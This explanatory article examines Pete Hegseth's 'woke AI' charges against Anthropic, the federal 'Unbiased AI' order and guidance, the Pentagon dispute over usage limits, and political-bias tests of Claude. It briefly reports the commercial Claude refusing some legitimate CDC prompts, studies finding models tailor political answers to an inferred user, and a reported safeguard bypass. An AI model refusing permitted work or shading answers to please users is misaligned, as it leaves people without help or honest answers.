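# Pete Hegseth on "woke AI" and Anthropic

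## What did "woke AI" mean before Hegseth applied it to the military?

"Woke AI" is a label that President Donald Trump's administration uses for artificial intelligence it considers shaped by left-wing ideology. Pete Hegseth, a former television host and National Guard officer, has run the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, as Trump's Defense Secretary since January 2025. In 2026 he applied the label to Anthropic, an American AI developer that campaigns for AI safety. Its main product is Claude, a large language model (LLM), which learns patterns from huge amounts of text, answers questions in ordinary language and can carry out tasks for its user.

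Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two limits from its usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with its product. The limits barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. NPR's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026) cited AI experts who consider "woke AI" a vague term. They said officials seem to use it both for any safety protection on a powerful model and for the belief that chatbots have a liberal bias. Anthropic's limits are a separate issue from bias, because forbidding a use in a contract doesn't change the model's answers. The White House's 2025 rules deal with slanted answers.

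### The July 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The word "woke" appears only in the title. The order instead defines "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) in the context of AI. Its definition includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex; manipulating how the races and sexes appear in a model's output; incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias; and discriminating by race or sex.

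The three examples that follow do not name a model or company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for people of other races. Output from a third stated that a user should not "misgender" someone even if that were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three are complaints about output. The second is also a complaint about a refusal that resulted from how the developer trained or filtered the model, and the objection was that the model treated races differently.

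Under the order, agency heads may buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not bend their answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

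A vendor can meet the duty to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Read literally, the second principle therefore targets ideological tuning that is both deliberate and hidden. A developer who discloses a slant can reasonably claim to comply.

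The order covers only federal purchases; Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Its definition of "agency" includes executive and military departments, so it covers the Pentagon. New LLM contracts must include the two principles, and agencies must revise existing ones where practicable. A vendor that breaches these terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. The order does not ban the vendor from other federal work or include anything like a supply chain risk designation, the formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security systems.

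The order gave a defense secretary less support than its title suggests. It directed the White House budget office to "make exceptions as appropriate for the use of LLMs in national security systems", a category that federal law defines to include systems for intelligence, command of military forces and weapons. It also does not mention limits on military use, require vendors to permit every lawful use, or forbid usage policies. Hegseth's best argument from the text would rest on the word "judgments", because a developer who trains a model to refuse military work on moral grounds has arguably encoded an ideological judgment in its output. That argument could apply to a model's refusals, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a contract term.

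### The budget office's guidance

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write implementing guidance, and its director, Russell Vought, missed the deadline by three weeks. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum he signed on 11 December 2025, repeats the two principles almost word for word. It drops "such as DEI" from the second, so the neutrality duty no longer singles out one ideology.

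He also wrote that the requirements "do not apply to national security systems", although he encouraged agencies to apply them there as far as practicable. A footnote cites the policies that do govern such systems, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Pentagon purchases for ordinary office work stayed covered. A month later Hegseth declared in a speech at SpaceX that his department's AI "will not be woke". Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* connects that line with the July 2025 order, whose rules were already optional for national security systems.

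Most of the memorandum is about paperwork. Every agency seeking to buy an LLM must ask the vendor for four things:

- its acceptable use policy, another name for a usage policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores;
- resources that help users get proper use out of the model;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

The first item, the acceptable use policy, bears directly on the later dispute. Vought described it as the document in which a developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses, and he treated it as something vendors normally have. Nothing in the memorandum makes a restrictive policy a breach of either principle. A footnote lets agencies weigh a vendor's disclosures when they compare offers, provided the solicitation includes relevant criteria, so an agency that disliked a vendor's restrictions could lawfully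 buy from another vendor.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask which outputs the safety filters restrict, how the model scored on tests for political bias, what training was done abroad, and what changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator. It should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which supports ending a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. He gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless his office decides otherwise.

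The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the ban had become a duty to disclose. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, thought this duty was weak because vendors may evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny.

The budget office appears not to have revised the memorandum in 2026, and the Department of Energy's May letter, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), still applied it. Change came instead through contract clauses, chiefly at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes a March draft that put the two principles in the same clause as a right to use the AI for any "lawful Government purpose", a condition Anthropic had resisted at the Pentagon. The drafters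 evidently saw neutral answers and unrestricted use as separate obligations. By June the agency had pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency issued a clause at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave its effective date as 19 October.

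According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the Pentagon's contracting office sent acquisition leaders its own guidance on truth-seeking and neutrality only that autumn. Hegseth had broken with Anthropic eight months earlier.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2025

When Trump signed the July 2025 order, Anthropic was nine days into a new Pentagon agreement. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI agents across a range of military work. In its own announcement, Anthropic said "strict usage policies" helped make Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". The statement was promotional, but it shows that Anthropic advertised its restrictions to the customer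 that later objected to them.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, before the agreement. The fullest account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's later lawsuit. Much of it rests on statements by Anthropic's staff, though the government did not dispute the facts given here. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, the versions Anthropic makes for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage restrictions already in place. In June 2025 Claude was authorised for the highest levels of unclassified government cloud work, and in August Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov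 to all three branches of government.

The same ruling describes how Anthropic restrains its models. The company trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The commercial version also has safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see these scores, and they cannot change the model's behaviour. Anthropic also has a usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit" for Pentagon work because the company has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

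The other kind of restraint, a model's own behaviour, caused trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get the CDC a usable model. A usage policy does not alter how a model behaves. Claude Gov partly addressed such complaints in advance. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic promised models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

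Anthropic's terms for government had loosened over time. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early exceptions for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, with bans still in place on censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The public terms are much tighter. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids weapons development, targeting and tracking people without their consent, but it lets the company tailor its restrictions for government customers.

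The Pentagon's terms included limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different grounds for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence.

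In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two.

### The criticism of autumn 2025

By then, officials had complained to the press about Anthropic's restrictions, but over law enforcement rather than military use. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in September that Anthropic had turned down contractors who wanted Claude for federal law enforcement work that included surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, suspected the company of enforcing its policy selectively, based on politics, and of keeping the wording vague so it could interpret the rules broadly. One said the policy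 amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs.

Part of this was a reasonable complaint from a customer. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance", while OpenAI's barred only "unauthorized monitoring", which left room for lawful police work. In some cases Claude was also the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so a contractor who disliked the terms could not easily switch to another. Albergotti pointed out that an agency using Microsoft Office does not have to worry about whether it is counting weapons or pencils in a spreadsheet. The suspicion of political enforcement had less support, since the officials offered no example of Anthropic allowing one agency what it denied another. Anthropic declined to comment.

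David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly applied the word "woke" to Anthropic a month later. He had helped draft the July 2025 order, according to NPR. His first attack on the company, on 14 October, did not use the term. It was a reply on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people were right to fear. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means steering regulation so that it burdens one's competitors. Sacks held Anthropic chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

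The charge of wokeness came after Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks replying that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic-run states such as California. His wording makes "Woke AI" a kind of regulation. 404 Media took Sacks to mean Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and its support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Sacks gave no example of a slanted answer from Claude, and the posts quoted there do not mention the Pentagon. He also denied that he was targeting Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

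Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), without naming Sacks or using the word "woke". He began with common ground: the Pentagon agreement, the offer of Claude across the federal government for $1, and Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. On regulation, he wrote that the company preferred a single federal standard and had opposed one provision of Trump's budget bill, a ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption Anthropic had supported. That answers the charge of harming small firms better than the charge of seeking influence, since a company can shape a law to its liking and still spare small firms.

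He then wrote that the claim that Anthropic's models were "uniquely politically biased" was unfounded, citing studies from the conservative Manhattan Institute and from Stanford that found other companies' models more slanted. He chose this evidence as an interested party, and the tests need a closer look than he gave them. He conceded that no company's model is politically balanced in every reply, and that developers never fully control what their models produce. The statement does not mention autonomous weapons or the surveillance restrictions that had annoyed officials in September.

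## What has Hegseth said about "woke AI" and about Anthropic?

In January 2026, Hegseth demanded that the Pentagon's AI not be "woke", without naming Anthropic. Six weeks later he attacked the company by name, accusing it of arrogance, betrayal and putting ideology above American lives. It was Trump who called Anthropic "woke", in his own post that afternoon.

### The memorandum of 9 January

Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a six-page memorandum to Pentagon leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). Most of it is about speed. He wanted an "AI-first" fighting force, ordered seven flagship projects, and told his staff to get vendors' newest models into service within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making a model behave as people intend).

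One paragraph, on the fifth page, deals with ideology, under a heading about clarifying "Responsible AI" by replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that DEI and "social ideology" have no place in the department, so it must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with their ability to answer users truthfully. This is close to the truth-seeking principle in the July 2025 order, which he did not cite. In his next sentence, he wrote that the department must "also" use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

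Hegseth made two separate demands of AI vendors, that their models be objective and that their contracts allow "any lawful use". A vendor could meet either demand without meeting the other. A neutral model, for example, might come with a contract that forbids many military uses. Hegseth's orders assigned the demands to different offices, with different deadlines. He gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for model objectivity as "a primary procurement criterion". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.

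Hegseth treats a contract term as a property of the model when he asks for "models free from usage policy constraints". Neither of his demands clearly covers refusals, which are probably the behaviour a soldier would find most annoying. A model that declines to help plan an air strike has not told the user anything false, and its training is not a usage policy.

Neither the word "woke" nor Anthropic's name appears in the memorandum, but Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon over this kind of clause.

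### The speech at SpaceX

Hegseth presented the strategy on 12 January at SpaceX's base in Starbase, Texas, where Musk, who runs the company, introduced him. According to the official transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he listed six "new rules", the fifth on responsible AI. He announced the end of "equitable AI" and of "DEI and social justice infusions" that he said constrained and confused the military's use of the technology. Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and within the laws that govern it. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

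Hegseth then said the Pentagon would judge models on whether they were factually accurate, relevant to the mission, and "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The 9 January memorandum had used nearly the same phrase, but with "usage policy" where Hegseth said "ideological" on 12 January. Under the new wording, a contract term that restricts military use counts as ideological whatever the vendor's reason for it. In his next lines, which made headlines, Hegseth said that the department's AI "will not be woke" and that the department was building weapons and systems, "not chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge".

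A Pentagon official used the same phrase, "ideological constraints", to a reporter that week, so the adjective in the speech was probably not a slip. The Pentagon's own news service was milder. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez described responsible AI as AI that understands that the department's mission is warfighting, not advancing social or political ideology. He quoted the sentence about fighting wars but left out the one about wokeness.

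Hegseth announced in the speech that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil later that month. He also promised leading models on every classified and unclassified network in the department. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* reported that Grok had just caused an international scandal by generating sexualised fake images of people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation on the day of the speech. Grok had also appeared to praise Hitler the previous July.

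Musk had marketed Grok as the alternative to "woke AI" from rivals, including Gemini. Yet in the same speech, Hegseth thanked Google for making Gemini available to about three million people at the Pentagon. He offered no evidence about how neutral either model's answers were, and the objectivity benchmarks he had ordered three days earlier were not due until April. He does not seem to have chosen which companies to welcome based on how slanted their models' answers were.

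Hegseth did not mention Anthropic, although he named Google, xAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Palantir and several others. Four companies held the Pentagon agreements of July 2025, but by early 2026 he was highlighting only xAI and Google, according to PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*. A person familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Albergotti (2026) that the line about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" referred specifically to Anthropic (*Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*).

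That claim rests on one anonymous source. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the line as a reference to the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, but it relied on news coverage, so the ruling adds little independent support. The circumstances still make the claim plausible. Albergotti reported that tension between Anthropic and the military had been building for weeks, and an administration official told him that the company's wish to control particular military uses went too far. Some people at Anthropic feared that the military would trust the models on the battlefield before they were ready, and that people would die as a result.

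If Hegseth meant Anthropic, the line was partly inaccurate, because Claude was already in use on classified networks and the two limits did not stop the Pentagon from using it in a military operation that winter.

### The meeting of 24 February

In that operation, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The Pentagon had used Claude through Palantir, a data analysis company that builds military software. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) repeated a report that Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir how its model had been used, and that Palantir told the Pentagon about the inquiry. By then, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, had been exchanging emails and draft contract language since early December without agreeing on the two limits.

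Hegseth brought his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and Michael to his meeting with Amodei, as well as the undersecretary for acquisition, the Pentagon's top lawyer and Hegseth's chief spokesman, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. A senior defence official described the mood as "not warm and fuzzy at all". Another source called it cordial and recalled no raised voices.

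The most detailed account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended. She has a stake in the dispute, but the government did not contest her description, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted it. Hegseth told the visitors that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns about surveillance and autonomous warfare were "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. Nothing in the court's summary of the meeting concerns DEI, political bias or the content of Claude's answers.

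According to Axios, Hegseth also repeated the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid. Amodei denied it and said the two companies had discussed only routine operating matters. He also said the two limits had never interfered with the Pentagon's work. Both accounts could be roughly sincere, since a customer who already expects an objection may hear one in a supplier's routine question.

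Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and to stop it from partnering with the Pentagon, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence.

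Early reports disagreed about the threat. One person close to the talks told Michigan Public (2026) that Hegseth had raised the possibility of cancelling the $200 million contract, while a Pentagon official spoke of compulsion and blacklisting. Heck's undisputed account supports the official's version.

The two threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to it. A defence official had more or less explained this before the meeting, telling Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because it needed the company immediately, and that "the problem for these guys is they are that good".

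Hegseth also set Anthropic a deadline of three days, while his January memorandum had given officials in his own department until July to put the clause into contracts.

At this point the press firmly tied "woke AI" to Anthropic. The headline on Angelo's article called the company a "'woke AI' startup", and he wrote that the administration had repeatedly condemned AI safeguards as "woke AI". But his quotes from Hegseth came from the January speech.

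### The posts of 27 February

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract wording looked like a compromise but included legal language that would let the military disregard the two limits whenever it liked (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*).

Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline expired. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and complained that it had tried to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the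 meantime.

Hegseth followed with a post on X a little over an hour later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts in full, and "woke" appears only in Trump's. Hegseth made the same charge in other words, accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He said it had hidden behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good and has many followers in AI safety. He called its refusal "corporate virtue-signaling" that placed "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives", and promised that American troops would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech".

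All this is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's view three days earlier that the concerns were understandable. Part of the difference must be the audience, since officials are often politer in a meeting than on X. Amodei had also publicly refused in the meantime, and Hegseth may have been sincerely angry about it. But on both days he objected to the same thing, a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could use its product for.

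Every specific grievance in the two posts is about terms of service and who controls military decisions, and neither post mentions a biased answer from Claude. Of the two demands in the January memorandum, only the one about usage policies was related to the break. Hegseth used ideology in his post to explain Anthropic's motives, and wrote that the company's "true objective" was to seize a veto over operations.

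Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, effective immediately. Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until the department had moved to "a better and more patriotic service". Hegseth called the decision final, but Michael sent Amodei another contract draft on 4 March.

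Hegseth's formal documents were drier and narrower. In a letter dated 3 March, he found that using Anthropic's products in certain Pentagon systems presented a supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. This excluded the company from procurements for national security systems, which is far less than a ban on all business with any military contractor. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that he used similar language in his notice to Congress, writing that Anthropic's products presented "a significant supply chain risk".

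### What he has said since

Hegseth returned to the subject before the Senate on 30 April. Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, asked whether a human would always be involved when the military used AI to choose lethal targets. She had mentioned Anthropic only in her preamble, but Hegseth began by complaining that the company would not agree to the Pentagon's terms, which he said was "like Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). He added that Anthropic "is run by an ideological lunatic" who should not have sole decision-making over what the military does.

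He did not name Amodei, but he almost certainly meant him. The target of his accusation of ideology had changed over time. In the January memorandum it was the way developers tune models, and three days later it was constraints on military use. In February it was Anthropic and Silicon Valley, and in April it was one man's character. The Boeing comparison doesn't depend on that accusation and would apply equally to a supplier with no politics.

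As Rosen kept pressing, Hegseth answered several times that the Pentagon follows the law, then that "humans make decisions", and finally that "AI is not making lethal decisions." He also told her that human involvement was part of the department's own terms. If so, Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare forbade something the Pentagon was not doing, and the disagreement was over whether a supplier could bind it to that limit. But his assurance described current practice, and he never quite said "always", as Rosen had asked him to. She cited a Pentagon directive that requires weapons to allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, though the department can rewrite its own directives. Rosen had also pointed to reports that the White House was helping agencies get around the designation to use Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth did not respond to that.

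On 3 June, the Pentagon formally denied Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026), which cites a government court brief. Ten days later, Hegseth wrote on X that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building three months earlier, forever, and that each passing day showed this had been right.

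A new dispute between Anthropic and the government seems to have prompted Hegseth's post. *Шеф Пентагона назвал правильным изгнание Anthropic из военного министерства*, Popov's article for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, links the post to a US directive that had led Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the authorities believed they had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Vesti's account deserves some caution because a state outlet has its own reasons to welcome such a dispute. If the account is right, Hegseth, who had broken with Anthropic because it restricted too much, was claiming vindication from a concern that its safeguards were too weak.

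Hegseth appears to have made no prominent remark about Anthropic in autumn 2026. Instead, Michael posted on 3 September, a week after a federal judge had ruled for Anthropic, that the company was still a designated supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, a bipartisan group of former officials asked the court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

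Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth's six-month deadline had already passed by then, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced since that the move is complete.

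## Does the label "woke" fit Anthropic's models and contract terms?

The charge that Anthropic is "woke" or ideological covers four complaints: that Claude's answers lean left, that Claude refuses government work, that the two limits are political, and that the company is partisan. The first is partly true, but it is also true of other companies' models that the Pentagon uses. Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic was about the two limits, which would restrict the Pentagon in the same way even if Claude's answers were perfectly neutral.

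### Claude's answers

Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, defended Claude in an op-ed for Nextgov, which Defense One also ran under the title *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise*. In 2025 she had given several leading models two political quizzes with more than 80 questions in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 regularly declined to choose an answer, even when she asked repeatedly, while the older Sonnet 4 had answered readily. She found it ironic that the government was blacklisting one of the models that best avoided political positions.

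The op-ed gives no scores, but her test appears to be the one in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which covers seven chatbots. The researchers used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each question three times in fresh chats and pressed up to five times if a chatbot would not choose. Most chose after one or two further prompts and scored left of centre. Gemini never chose, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, but with a note that its choice was arbitrary. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, but its result on the Pew quiz was still "establishment liberal".

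Declining to take a quiz is weak evidence of neutrality, and other researchers did get answers from Sonnet 4.5. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 scored between -1.10 and -1.18 on the same 62 statements, on a scale from -2 (left) to 2 (right). GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored in the same range. But when the researchers presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, the six models they tested moved to the right. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left. Some of the measured slant may therefore come from models tailoring answers to the presumed views of a typical tester.

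Anthropic instead measures whether a model helps both political sides with equal depth and evidence. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one prompt from a Democratic angle on healthcare and one from a Republican angle. Claude scored well, but Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, although GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Sonnet's 92% of the time on a sample. Claude also ran with a system prompt calling for balance, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one.

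Claude did worse in the Washington Post's test. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models more than two dozen policy questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and sorted the arguments by hand. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%.

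| Developer | Even-handedness score (Anthropic, November 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (The Decoder, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 95% (Opus 4.1), 94% (Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

An Anthropic spokesman told the Post that few people use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. That is fair, but Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same word limit. The Decoder made the better objection that the conservative position on some of the questions conflicts with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer isn't necessarily biased.

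*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), a preregistered experiment, found a different pattern in Opus 4.8. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Claude declined to take a side in 92% of its abortion answers, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5. It took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, but with everyone else only about 3%. Some of those conservatives got a liberal answer and others an anti-abortion one. Claude treated users unequally, but not in the way the administration complains about.

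Anthropic reported refusal rates of only 3% to 5% for its models. The gap exists largely because Timoneda counts it as a refusal when a model presents both sides without choosing one, while Anthropic counts only a failure to help.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the newest study and the one that best supports the administration's case. Between 13 September and 12 October 2026, Vasilyev had Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot score 40 presidential actions from -5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States. The averages were +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Joe Biden's, -0.67 for Trump's first term and -2.95 for his second. All the models ranked the administrations in that order. However, Opus 5 had helped to select the actions. The study also has no independent measure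 of how much good or harm each action did, so a low score could reflect bias, sound judgment or some of both.

Amodei's October 2025 claim that Claude is not "uniquely" biased therefore holds up well, though a claim that Claude is neutral would not. These researchers tested commercial models, not Claude Gov, so their results are only indirect evidence about the model the Pentagon used for national security work.

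Anthropic deliberately tunes Claude's political behaviour and has published some of the traits it trains for. These include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and acknowledging "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treated the second trait as a concession to political demands, and Fortune (2025) also put Anthropic's announcement in the context of the campaign over "woke AI". Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. The tuning is disclosed and aims for balance, so the July 2025 order gives a vendor little reason to fear it.

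Brookings and Anthropic both acknowledge that neutrality and political bias have no accepted definition, and many scholars think a middle position is itself political. Wirtschafter called the order's aim "an impossible objective, but not an unreasonable one". She also wrote that the case against Anthropic rested on a testable claim about bias in its models. That is true of the "woke" label, but Hegseth's specific complaints were about contract terms, and testing the models for bias can't resolve those.

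### Refusals

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the commercial Claude's refusals at the CDC in 2025. Those refusals probably came from caution about biology, since an agency that studies dangerous pathogens will ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous customer. If so, they show a real defect in a product for government, but not a left-wing bias.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. Anthropic's witness said government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, though the witness had an obvious interest in saying so.

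Claude Gov could still decline a request because of its training, even though Anthropic built it to refuse less and its monitor cannot block an answer. But the CDC incident is evidence about a different version of Claude.

### The two limits

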